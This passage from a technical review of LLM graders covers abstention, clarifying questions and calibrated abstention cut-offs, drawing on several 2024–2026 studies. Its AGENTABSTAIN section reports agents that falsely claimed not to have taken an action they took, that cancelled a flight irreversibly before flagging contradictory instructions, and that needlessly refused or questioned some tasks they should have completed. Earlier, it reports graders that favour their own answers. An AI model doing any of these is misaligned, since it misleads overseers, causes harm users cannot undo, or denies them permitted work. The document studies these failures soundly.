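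If the grader fails these checks, the developer can require it to give a verdict and a confidence for every item, then apply the threshold in code. This also allows separate thresholds for passes and fails, which none of these prompts tested. The method requires labelled items from the task the grader will perform.

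## Graders that were given the option to abstain

Two studies from 2026 gave graders a label for abstaining and counted how often they used it. Most of the graders almost never did, partly because the instructions in both studies gave them little opportunity to. This is a problem only if the graders could have identified their wrong verdicts as doubtful.

### Physicians and models grading the same answers

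Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared ten physicians with nine language models as graders on a benchmark called MedQADE. The questions came from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for a state examination, each with one gap to fill. Five models each answered 3,800 questions, producing 19,000 short answers. The graders labelled each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain".

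The nine models graded all 19,000 answers. All ten physicians graded the answers to a core of 200 questions, and two or three of them graded each of the remaining answers. The table shows agreement with the physicians' majority verdict on the core questions, and abstention on all questions. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians' row compares each physician with the majority of the other nine.

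| Grader | Agreement | Cohen's κ | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions | Abstained, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.3% | 0.71 | 2.68% (median) | 13.74% (median) | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0.62 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83.0% | 0.60 | 0.08% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |
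| GPT-5.4 Nano | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 0.56 | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.0% | 0.54 | 0.08% | 1.38% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.8% | 0.44 | 4.86% | 3.62% | 4.23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 0.33 | 5.26% | 7.50% | 6.41% |

The physicians abstained more as the questions got harder, but their rates varied widely. On the hardest questions, the middle half of the physicians had abstention rates between 7% and 41%. Among the models, only GPT-5 Nano showed a similar rise, and it abstained in 11 of 800 answers (1.38%) on the hardest questions.

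The two smallest models abstained most and agreed least with the physicians, even though the agreement figures exclude the answers on which they abstained. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest. A high abstention rate therefore does not indicate good judgement, and these two models may have applied the label badly.

The comparison by difficulty favours the physicians, because they set the difficulty levels themselves. A physician who knows little about a subject is likely both to rate its questions as hard and to abstain on them. The physicians also often disagreed about which questions were hard. Philipp and colleagues asked the models to rate difficulty too but did not analyse those ratings, so we can't tell whether the models abstained more on questions they rated as hard.

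### Whether rare abstention is a fault

Gemini 3 Flash graded every answer and agreed with the majority almost as often as a typical physician did. The physicians' 88.3% agreement rate covers only the answers they chose to grade. On this evidence, Gemini had no obvious need to abstain more often.

The instructions also gave the model little reason to abstain. The prompt cast it as a medically knowledgeable person and told it to abstain only if it lacked the expertise to judge an answer with confidence. An answer too vague to assess counted as incorrect, so missing detail was not a reason to abstain. Of the three reasons to withhold a verdict set out at the start, only ignorance applied.

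Every grader also saw the flashcard's own answer, so graders less often lacked the knowledge to judge. A grader that sees "vitamin K" on the card and "phylloquinone" in the candidate answer only has to know that these are the same substance. The prompt told graders to use the card's answer for orientation and not as the standard for judging, but seeing it still makes the task easier. The physicians saw it too, so it cannot by itself explain why they abstained more. A more likely reason is that each physician knows some specialties much better than others, while a large model was trained on text about all of them.

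Chow's rule is another reason to be cautious about calling this a fault. A grader that had an 88% chance of being right on every answer should abstain only if a wrong verdict did more than about seven times as much harm as a right one did good. But the chance is unlikely to be the same on every answer. If a tenth of Gemini's verdicts were no better than coin tosses, abstaining on those would cut its rate of disagreement with the physicians from 12.2% to 8.0%.

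In Philipp and colleagues' study, Gemini disagreed with the majority on roughly 120 of the 979 core answers that had one, and its labels gave a developer no way to find them. The study did not measure whether Gemini could have picked out those answers. Philipp and colleagues collected no confidence scores and did not report the graders' agreement by difficulty.

Some of these graders' mistakes would also be hard to catch by abstention. Five of the models graded their own answers as well as other models' answers, and four of them marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other model families did. When a model gives a wrong answer because of something false it has learned, the same error is likely to make it mark that answer correct rather than abstain. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing a grader from a different model family.

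### Graders that could answer "cannot assess"

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, let graders abstain on a wider range of material. They assembled nine sets of items from seven benchmarks, including chemistry answers, health advice, school essays and conversations with chatbots. Each of the 5,003 grading decisions paired one text with one criterion.

Three of the graders were fast, inexpensive language models that write a verdict and an explanation: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, JEV (the commercial grader from the section on measurement) and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and no text. The table shows how many times each grader abstained.

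| Material | Pairs | JEV | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers and health advice, yes-or-no criteria | 1,225 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 250 | 17 | 23 | 11 | 21 | 14 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 360 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Long answers to everyday questions (LFQA) | 360 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Essays and short dialogue replies | 2,808 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

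On the yes-or-no criteria, graders could abstain by answering "CANNOT_ASSESS", which the instructions defined as "Insufficient evidence to determine either way (use rarely)". No grader ever did. JEV returned 249 wrong verdicts on these 1,225 pairs, and the highest probability it gave to "CANNOT_ASSESS" on any pair was 29%.

JEV's probabilities nevertheless indicated which verdicts were doubtful. Rao and Callison-Burch also had JEV grade a larger set of 8,392 chemistry pairs with a plain yes-or-no question. JEV was wrong 46% of the time when its probability of "yes" was within 10 percentage points of 50%, and less than 10% of the time when it was at least 40 points away. A threshold on the probability would have removed many near-random verdicts that the abstention label missed. The label's definition may explain the difference, because the grader saw the whole chemistry answer and so seldom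 lacked evidence in the literal sense.

### What the graders abstained on

The other seven sets mostly use graded scales, such as "No", "Somewhat" and "Yes", and the option to abstain is instead labelled "Cannot assess / not applicable". JEV abstained on 28 of its 3,414 verdicts here (0.8%), and these abstentions were far from random.

Seventeen of JEV's 28 abstentions concerned one criterion, which asked whether a chatbot was able to recover from its own errors. The question applies only if the chatbot made errors. Five people rated each of the 25 conversations on this criterion, and they answered "N/A" in 29 of their 125 ratings, mostly with a note that there had been no error. JEV's abstentions closely matched theirs.

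| People who answered "N/A" | Conversations | JEV abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 7 | 7 |
| One | 8 | 7 |
| None | 10 | 3 |

JEV answered "No" on the other eight conversations, where the human label was always "Somewhat" or "Yes". Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human labels depend on a condition the criterion doesn't state. People who saw no error mostly answered "N/A", so the remaining ratings probably came from people who had seen an error and were judging the recovery. If so, the criterion needs repair. A developer could first ask whether the chatbot made an error and ask about recovery only if it did.

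Eight more of JEV's abstentions were on a criterion about factual correctness, mostly for replies with few facts to check. One reply read "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." Human annotators had given six of the eight replies the top score, but they had no option to abstain. Two further abstentions were on the accuracy of answers that made no factual claim, one of which was a joke. Only the last of the 28 abstentions was clearly mistaken. It was on whether a chatbot's question about the colour pink was interesting, which a reader can judge.

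The three language models abstained mostly on the same error-recovery criterion, and largely on the same conversations. They were instructed to abstain only if a text was garbled, referred to content they could not see, or could not be judged on the question asked, and not to abstain out of uncertainty when there was some evidence. JEV did not receive these instructions but behaved in much the same way.

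Neither study therefore tested abstention as Chow's rule describes it, where a grader abstains because its verdict is too likely to be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch also caution that their two abstention options differed in wording, type of scale and material, so they cannot tell which of these caused the difference in results.

### Confident errors that several graders share

A developer might accept that graders rarely abstain and instead pass low-confidence verdicts to a second grader. This arrangement, called a cascade, works best when the two graders make different mistakes. JEV seemed a good grader to pair with a language model because it is built differently and writes no reasoning.

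Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same pairs. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer.

Some repetition is inevitable, because graders that are generally too strict will often be wrong in the same direction. The researchers therefore calculated how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other pairs with the same criterion and human label, which gave an expected repetition rate of 50.3%. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

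Some of these "errors" may reflect disagreement about the correct label. For 72 of JEV's 84 confident errors, several people had rated the pair, and they disagreed with each other in 62 of those cases. They were unanimous in the other ten, so disagreement among raters does not explain those errors.

The human raters may also have followed conventions that the graders' rubrics left out. The school essays are the clearest example. People placed 36% of these ratings in the top two of five levels, while JEV and the three language models placed at most 4% there. JEV's score matched the human label on 13.4% of the essay ratings, but would have matched on 50.4% if each of its scores had been one level higher. The raters had been trained to score essays by pupils learning English and may have judged them against what such pupils usually write, whereas the graders' criterion described the top level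 as "native-like facility".

The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the errors and ran no experiment to test it. The Decider used the same rubric and scored the essays much closer to the human ratings, so the rubric's wording cannot fully explain the errors. But if a rubric omits a convention, a grader can misapply the rubric with complete confidence, and neither abstention nor a second grader with the same rubric will help.

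### Why a second grader added so little

A cascade can do better or worse than its second grader alone only on the pairs where it keeps the first grader's verdict:

accuracy of cascade − accuracy of second grader = (K₁ − K₂)/N

Here K₁ is the number of kept pairs that only the first grader gets right, K₂ is the number that only the second gets right, and N is the total number of pairs. For example, if the first grader keeps 60 of 100 pairs, with K₁ = 3 and K₂ = 2, the cascade gains one percentage point.

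When JEV was the first grader, K₁ was very small. In the best cascade for each set with graded scales, JEV was right and the second grader wrong on at most 14 kept pairs. JEV's confidence was somewhat useful for ranking right verdicts above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six of the seven sets. However, the language models repeated JEV's errors most often when JEV's confidence was highest, which is when a cascade keeps the first verdict.

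The largest gain over the best single grader was 2.7 points. This figure is biased upward because the researchers chose the threshold using the labels of the same items on which they measured the gain. With thresholds chosen on half the items and tested on the rest, JEV's cascades in the main experiment gained at most 1.5 points on average. They did worse than the best single grader on six of the nine sets, by up to 7.3 points.

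More expensive language models also repeated about 95% of JEV's confident errors, and using them as the second grader gained at most 1.7 points over the best single grader of either price level. The Decider's cascades also gained little, in their case because the Decider was already the best single grader, or tied for best, on six of the nine sets.

None of the voting panels that Rao and Callison-Burch tried was clearly more accurate than its best member. In MedQADE, the best panel of five graders had a κ of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though Philipp and colleagues chose the panel using the same questions they measured it on, which tends to inflate the panel's score.

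On seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the most accurate language model for less than half its cost. JEV graded all nine sets for about 6 cents, compared with $20.59 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A developer who wants fewer errors needs a second opinion that differs from the first grader's when the first grader is wrong. It can come from a person or from a grader with evidence that the first one lacked. The developer can test a proposed second grader on a few hundred labelled items by counting how many of the first grader's confident errors it corrects. Careful calibration of the threshold can guarantee an error rate, as a later section explains, but it cannot correct a mistake that both graders make.

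### When graders abstain often

Graders often abstain when an item is visibly defective and the prompt allows it. In the *MM-JudgeBias* experiment with an "N/A" option, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL abstained almost half the time on one group of deliberately altered items, while LLaVA-Critic, a model trained for grading, rarely did. When the graders did give scores, these were as unreliable as before, so the option filtered out only some of the defective items.

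In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), models had to identify the court ruling that supported a legal argument, or report that none of those listed did. This is answering rather than grading, but the task resembles checking a citation. JEV abstained on 26.2% of the questions that had a correct answer, while every language model abstained on fewer than 8%. But when no correct ruling was listed, JEV's rate of choosing a wrong one was 7.7 percentage points lower than Gemini's. JEV almost never abstained on rubrics but abstained the most on these legal questions, so a developer cannot assume that a grader's abstention rate will carry over from one task to another.

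### An "I don't know" option in product search

A search engineer published a test of a strongly worded option to abstain. The engineer asked a language model which of two furniture products better matched a customer's query, showing it only the product names, and compared its choices with human ratings for 1,000 pairs. A second prompt let the model answer "Neither". It told the model to assume that neither product was better unless there was compelling evidence, and to choose one only if confident.

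The engineer also asked each question twice, swapping the order of the products the second time, and discarded the verdict if the two answers differed. The table shows counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Accuracy of verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 249 | 0 | 75% |
| "Neither" allowed | 146 | 25 | 829 | 85% |
| Forced choice in both orders | 579 | 79 | 342 | 88% |
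| "Neither" allowed, in both orders | 108 | 11 | 881 | 91% |

Allowing "Neither" raised accuracy by 10 points but left 83% of the pairs without a verdict. It removed 605 right verdicts and 224 wrong ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong verdict did at least 2.7 times as much harm as a right one did good. If the model's other verdicts stayed the same, it would have been right on 73% of the pairs it declined, only slightly below its 75% on all pairs without the option.

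Swapping the order was far more selective. It removed 172 right verdicts and 170 wrong ones, about the split that guessing would produce on those pairs, so the break-even penalty was about 1. However, swapping cannot detect an error that the model makes in both orders.

The results were similar when the model saw only each product's category. With full product descriptions, the "Neither" option gave slightly higher accuracy than swapping, 79% against 77%, but its coverage was 10%, compared with 73% for swapping. This is a single informal test, and the prompt's wording may have caused much of the loss of coverage. Moon found that wording had a similarly large effect on models that answer questions.

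### Ready-made templates and published advice

Some software lets graders answer "uncertain" by default. In UQLM, a toolkit from the American health company CVS Health, the standard grading template has the grader choose between "correct", "uncertain" and "incorrect". The software turns these verdicts into scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, according to the company's *Ternary Judge (True/False/Uncertain)*.

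Scoring "uncertain" as 0.5 makes averaging easy but discards information. Two graders average 0.5 if both reply "uncertain" or if one replies "correct" and the other "incorrect". A developer should keep the original verdicts as well as the scores, so that uncertainty can be distinguished from disagreement. CVS Health recommends the template for most uses but reports no test of how often graders choose "uncertain" or whether they choose it on the right items.

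The advice to let a grader reply "Unknown" when it lacks information, mentioned in the opening section, is sensible but incomplete, because the results above suggest that a grader's use of the option depends heavily on what the prompt says it is for. The instruction "use rarely" produced no abstentions in 1,225 pairs, while "only if you are confident" left most furniture pairs undecided. If the prompt listed separate replies for missing evidence, a criterion that does not apply and a doubtful judgement, the developer could at least see what to fix.

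Developers can test a prompt that lets the grader abstain by copying a few dozen items and deleting the evidence each verdict depends on, such as the database record for a claimed booking. The grader should abstain on the altered copies and return verdicts on the originals. If it gives firm verdicts on both, the option to abstain is not working.

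## Asking for the missing information instead of abstaining

An abstention leaves an item undecided even when a single fact would settle it. If someone can supply that fact, a grader may do better to ask for it than to guess or abstain, as long as the expected benefit of the reply outweighs the burden of asking. Experiments suggest that language models often fail to notice that information is missing, and when they do ask, they may choose the wrong question or use the reply badly.

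### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader can't see the airline's database, and 80% of such reports are true. Under the penalties from the theory section (10 for a wrong pass, 2 for a wrong fail and 1 for an abstention), the average penalty is 2 for passing the item, 1.6 for failing it and 1 for abstaining. Without further information, the grader should abstain.

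The value of asking is the amount by which the reply is expected to reduce the penalty:

value of asking = lowest expected penalty without the reply − average of the lowest expected penalties after each possible reply

The grader should ask if this value exceeds the cost of the question.

| Source of the reply | Average penalty after the reply | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| A database that is always right | 0 | 1 |
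| A source that is right 90% of the time | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| A database that is always right but answers only 60% of queries | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The agent, which always claims to have made the booking | 1 | 0 |

With the source that is right 90% of the time, the grader passes the item if the reply confirms the booking and fails it otherwise. It then wrongly passes 2% of items and wrongly fails 8%, so the average penalty is 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36. The agent's own claim gives the grader no information, because the agent would make the same claim whether or not the booking existed.

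A question can also be unnecessary because the grader is already nearly sure. If 97% of the agent's reports were true, passing them all would give an average loss of only 0.3, so no reply could reduce the loss by more than that. A database query with a penalty of 0.5 would then be wasteful, but it would be worthwhile if only 80% of the reports were true.

### Noticing the gap and choosing the question

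*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact, along with a list of questions to choose from. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many she has now, so the useful question is how many she had at first. The table shows how often four models chose a useful question.

| Model | School mathematics | Logic | Planning |
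|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 27% | 24% |

The logic and planning problems were harder partly because they offered about 38 and 46 options on average, far more than the mathematics problems. Gemini could solve every logic problem in at least one version with a missing fact restored, yet it chose a useful question for only 37% of them, so the models' reasoning ability doesn't explain the logic results. A conventional search program limited to ten steps found a useful question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems. When a grading task has a fixed structure, such as a list of records that every verdict requires, ordinary code may therefore find what is missing more reliably than a model.

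The researchers also mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to reply "not sure" when a fact was missing. Although 41.8% of the planning problems were incomplete, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude replied "not sure" to only 0.7%, 1.4% and 4.6% of all the planning problems. Noticing a gap correlated only weakly with identifying the missing fact (0.09 to 0.29), so a developer should test them separately.

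*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) uses one grading prompt to check whether a model's response recognises that a mathematics problem is incomplete, and another to check whether it asks for the missing information. A model could pass the first check and fail the second, much as the reasoning models in the section on training often detected that a problem was unsolvable but answered anyway.

Other models make the opposite error and report missing information too often. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) asked five early chatbots whether queries were ambiguous. The best, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, averaged 54% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

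Some of the ambiguous queries left out a necessary detail, such as the year in "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" On this part of the test, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that Llama-2-70B called about 85% of the clear queries ambiguous. ChatGPT did so for about 25% of the clear queries, but it recognised only about 25% of the ambiguous ones. If it had asked a question whenever it called a query ambiguous, it would have asked about clear queries as often as about ambiguous ones. Human raters judged only about half of its clarifying questions helpful.

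### Prompting a model to ask

A developer can tell a model to ask for more information when it needs it. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with medical exam questions. The model began with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, it could ask the patient a question or choose one of the listed answers. A second model played the patient and replied with facts from the full medical record.

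The table shows error rates for two of the four models tested. The general cases came from a medical licensing dataset, and the skin cases from a smaller set of 140.

| Model and cases | Full record | Initial facts, no questions | Prompted to ask | Separate confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, general | 15.3% | 41.5% | 44.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5, general | 44.2% | 54.4% | 57.8% | 49.8% |
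| Llama-3-70B, skin | 17.9% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-3.5, skin | 17.9% | 46.4% | 55.0% | 40.7% |

Prompting the models to ask for missing information lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3% relative to answering from the initial facts alone. However, GPT-4 improved on both sets of cases, and Llama-3-70B improved slightly on the skin cases, though by much less than the margin of error.

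The models asked no questions in most cases. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or requested facts that were not in the record. The researchers removed its repeated questions and rewrote the remaining exchange as a paragraph of patient information. This raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, to 2.3 points above its accuracy without questions. The replies therefore contained useful information, but GPT-3.5 used it poorly when it came as a conversation.

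### Checking confidence before asking

The last column of the table shows a different arrangement, in which the model must assess its confidence before asking or answering. In the best version, the model explains what it knows and rates its confidence on a five-point scale. It does this three times, and the software averages the ratings. If the average is below a threshold, a separate prompt has the model write a question. Otherwise, the model answers.

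This arrangement beat both the simple prompt and answering without questions in all four rows. By the table's figures, however, it recovered only 9% to 53% of the accuracy lost by not having the full record. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers reported results for the threshold that worked best.

Accuracy generally rose as the threshold became stricter and the model asked more questions. When the model instead had to ask every patient the same number of questions, accuracy eventually fell as that number grew. Extra questions can reduce accuracy if a model handles irrelevant replies badly.

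The explanations had little effect on when the model asked a question, but they improved the questions themselves. In one example, the patient had not mentioned any history of liver disease. The explanation included this gap, and the next question was about yellow skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. A confidence score alone would not have given the question-writing prompt this information.

*MediQ* does not report how often the model asks needless questions. Measuring this would require cases in which the model already had enough information at the start. *ALFA* (2025) uses the same simulated consultations to compare models trained to write questions. It keeps the confidence check and the answering model fixed, so a difference in diagnostic accuracy can be attributed to the questions and the replies they obtain.

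### Training a model to ask

Ordinary preference training may discourage clarifying questions because annotators compare single replies, and a complete answer can look better than a question even if it misinterprets the request. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead judged each question by the answer it eventually led to.

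For each query, the researchers simulated several users who each expected a different answer. A model proposed clarifying questions, the simulated users replied, and a second model answered each user. The researchers preferred the question that led to the expected answer for the most users. When they compared asking with answering directly, they resolved ties in favour of the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

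On 1,960 factual queries, a Llama-3-8B model that never asked for missing information had an F1 score of 24.8. F1 here measures how well the model's answers matched those the users expected. A version trained with the new method to ask every time scored 36.5, and one trained with an ordinary reward model scored 30.9.

These gains probably overstate the benefit of asking. The score also rose from 31.2 to 42.9 on queries with only one expected answer, where there was no ambiguity to resolve. GPT-4 played the users in this test and knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained that answer word for word, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. A real user who doesn't know the answer could not give such hints.

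The researchers also trained models to choose between asking and answering. For Llama-2-7B, the table compares this approach with other ways of making that decision. "Agreement" is the share of decisions that matched human labels of whether the query was ambiguous.

| How the system decided | Questions asked | Answer F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 23.4 | 52.1% |
| One model trained to ask or answer | 56% | 24.3 | 53.7% |
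| A separate model trained to detect when to ask | 54% | 23.9 | 59.0% |
| A separate model prompted to detect ambiguity | 65% | 15.6 | 49.2% |

The trained model was barely better than chance at deciding when to ask. Judging by its agreement rate, it asked questions about roughly 53% of the clear queries and 58% of the ambiguous ones. The same calculation gives about 44% and 61% for the separately trained model, which asked fewer needless questions by the human labels but gave slightly worse answers. Some questions that people considered needless may have helped the model, either because the replies contained hints or because it had misunderstood a clear query.

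As in *MediQ*, prompting worked worst. The two studies give less clear evidence on whether to separate the decision to ask from the rest of the task. A separate confidence check clearly helped in *MediQ*, but the comparison was with simple prompting. In this study, training the detector separately worked no better than joint training.

### Agents that should stop or ask before acting

Asking too late can be as harmful as not asking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 recent models as agents with access to simulated email, files, bank accounts and other services. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

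The table shows the share of pairs that five of the models handled correctly in four of the eight situations tested, and their average over all eight.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | Missing tool | Conflicting evidence | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 33% | 97% | 37% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 50% | 80% | 40% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 37% | 86% | 27% | 53.4% |
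| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 33% | 75% | 30% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 49% | 53% | 79% | 33% | 47.8% |

Each situation has only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. The differences between situations are larger. Agents usually recognised that they lacked a tool, but often went ahead when two sources disagreed. In one such task, an agent had to confirm that a document was the approved 2024 draft, but the file's own data listed the version as 2024 while the official registry listed 2025. A grader that checks a claim against several records could face the same conflict.

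On average, the models went ahead with 41% of the tasks where they should have stopped or asked a question. They also failed 19% of the tasks they should have completed. Some of those failures were probably mistakes in carrying out the task, so the rate of needless refusals and questions was at most 19%. Because the researchers scored refusals and questions alike, the results do not show how often the models asked for the missing information.

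The 41% includes several kinds of failure. In 17.8% of the tasks that called for stopping, the agent took no harmful action but did not explain the problem either, so the user would not know what information to supply. In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed it had not. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, when asking the user could no longer restore the original booking.

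Many agents ignored relevant information they already had. On tasks where the problem became visible only while the agent was working, a tool had already returned the warning sign in 74% of failures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks an action when information or authority is missing, then seeks clarification, runs a check or hands the task to someone else. The checkpoint resembles *MediQ*'s confidence check, but it controls actions instead of answers.

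### What a grader could ask, and of whom

None of these studies tested graders that could ask questions, and there may be no published test of such a grader. Many grading set-ups don't allow questions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 models graded Thai bar-exam essays in a single pass, with no search or other tools. Each model received the question, an official answer, the student's essay and the grading regulations, and had to return a score.

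If the rubric is unclear, the grader should ask the rubric's author. For example, it might ask whether an answer that is true but less specific than the reference counts as correct. If 60 answers in a batch raise the same doubt, one clear ruling could save up to 60 human checks. The developer should collect such questions, add the ruling to the rubric and regrade the whole batch, so that earlier verdicts follow the same rule.

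Asking the model being graded is riskier. If the model gives three names, a grader could reasonably ask which one is its final answer, but even this gives the model a second chance that other models may not get. A question such as "Did you account for the tax?" also reveals a likely mistake. If the test is meant to measure a model's first answer, the grader should not ask such questions.

When the grader lacks a fact or a record, it can query a database or search tool. Search also suits a grader that is unsure of its own knowledge, as the next section covers. A database query often takes fewer resources than other questions, and it reveals nothing to the model being graded. If verdicts always depend on the same record, however, the developer should supply it with every item instead of relying on the grader to request it.

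The experiments suggest some ways to design such a grader, but these would need testing. Before the grader returns a verdict, a separate call could identify what is missing, and another could use that explanation to write the question. The software could add the reply to the evidence as plain text, without the surrounding conversation. It could also limit the number of questions per item.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) is a useful model for the test itself. It removes or obscures three to five necessary facts in each software or data task and stores them in a list. The agent can question a simulated human, who supplies a fact only if the question directly targets it, so a vague request for more details yields no facts.

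A developer could extend the previous section's deleted-evidence test by letting the grader ask for what is missing. The grader would judge the incomplete copies of labelled items twice, once with permission to ask and once without, and the difference in error rates would show how much the questions helped. Letting it ask about the complete originals too would show how often it asked unnecessarily.

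## Abstention rules with a guaranteed error rate

Even a grader that can look up missing facts will return some verdicts that a developer should not use. The developer can leave abstention to ordinary code, which discards any verdict whose uncertainty is above a cut-off. With the right statistical procedure, the developer can use labelled items to choose a cut-off that limits the selective error rate.

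The developer sets two numbers. The first, α, is the highest selective error rate they will tolerate, for example 10%. The second, δ, is the chance they will accept that the sample of labelled items produces a cut-off whose selective error rate exceeds α, usually 5% or 10%.

### From observed errors to a guarantee

Suppose a cut-off accepts m of the labelled verdicts, and w of those are wrong. The observed error rate, w/m, may be low by luck. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published a method for calculating how high the true error rate, R, could plausibly be.

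If the verdicts are independent and each is wrong with probability R, the chance of seeing w errors or fewer is

P(w or fewer errors) = Σ C(m, k) × R^k × (1 − R)^(m − k), summed from k = 0 to k = w

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m. This chance falls as R rises, because a grader that errs more often is less likely to have so few errors. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of R at which the chance has fallen to δ.

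The bound is below the true error rate only if the sample contains so few errors that, at the true rate, the probability of seeing that few or fewer was below δ. Such samples occur with probability at most δ, so the true error rate is at or below the bound with confidence of at least 1 − δ.

With no errors, the sum has only one term, (1 − R)^m. A grader that is wrong 5% of the time would give 59 correct verdicts in a row with probability 0.95^59, or 4.85%. Since this is below 5%, 59 accepted verdicts without an error are enough to certify an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 verdicts the probability is 5.1%, slightly too high. Certifying an error rate below 1% takes 299 verdicts without an error.

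When the sample contains errors, a spreadsheet can calculate the bound. For 10 errors in 200 verdicts, an observed rate of 5%, the formula BETA.INV(0.95, 11, 190) gives a bound of 8.3%. At the same observed rate, the bound is 21.6% for one error in 20 verdicts and 5.9% for 100 errors in 2,000.

### Why trying many cut-offs needs a correction

The bound holds for a cut-off that the developer fixed in advance. A developer who tries many cut-offs and keeps the one with the best result is more likely to choose one that passed by chance. Suppose the true error rate is slightly above the limit at each of 20 cut-offs. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing the test, so if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. Real cut-offs accept many of the same verdicts, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

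The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of cut-offs. With 20 cut-offs, each test must meet a δ of 0.25%, so certifying an error rate below 5% takes 117 error-free verdicts instead of 59.

Jung and colleagues use fixed sequence testing, which avoids this drawback. The developer tests the cut-offs in an order set beforehand, from the strictest to the most lenient, stops at the first failure and keeps the last cut-off that passed. This procedure can select a cut-off that breaks the limit only if the first such cut-off in the sequence passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, so every test can use the full δ.

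This works only if the first cut-off accepts enough verdicts. With 20 verdicts and no errors, the bound is still 13.9%, so a search with a 10% limit would stop immediately. A simpler option for developers with plenty of labels is to choose a cut-off by any method on half of the labelled items, then test only that cut-off on the other half.

### Trust or Escalate

At the ICLR conference in 2025, Jung and colleagues presented a method in which a grader compares two answers and predicts which one most people would prefer. Its confidence score comes from "simulated annotators". The grader receives five examples of one person's past choices and predicts which answer that person would choose from the new pair. It repeats this for four other people, and the software averages the token probabilities for each answer across the five predictions. The higher average is the confidence score, which is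 low if the simulated people disagree.

This reduced GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error (ECE) from 22 to 10 percentage points on a set of chatbot answers, and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. But when the researchers replaced the people's choices in the examples with random ones, ECE still fell to 11 points and AUROC still reached 0.71. Most of the improvement on this set therefore came from averaging over several prompts with examples, and little from imitating real people.

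The full system is a chain of three graders. Mistral-7B grades first, GPT-3.5-turbo grades the items on which it abstains, and GPT-4-turbo grades what remains. The developer calibrates the chain as follows:

1. Find the first grader's cut-off by fixed sequence testing, using a third of δ.
2. Remove the labelled items that this grader accepts.
3. Repeat both steps for the second and third graders on the items that are left.

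The overall error rate is a weighted average of the three graders' error rates, so it can exceed the limit only if at least one grader's rate does. Each grader's rate has at most a δ/3 chance of exceeding the limit, so the overall rate has at most a δ chance.

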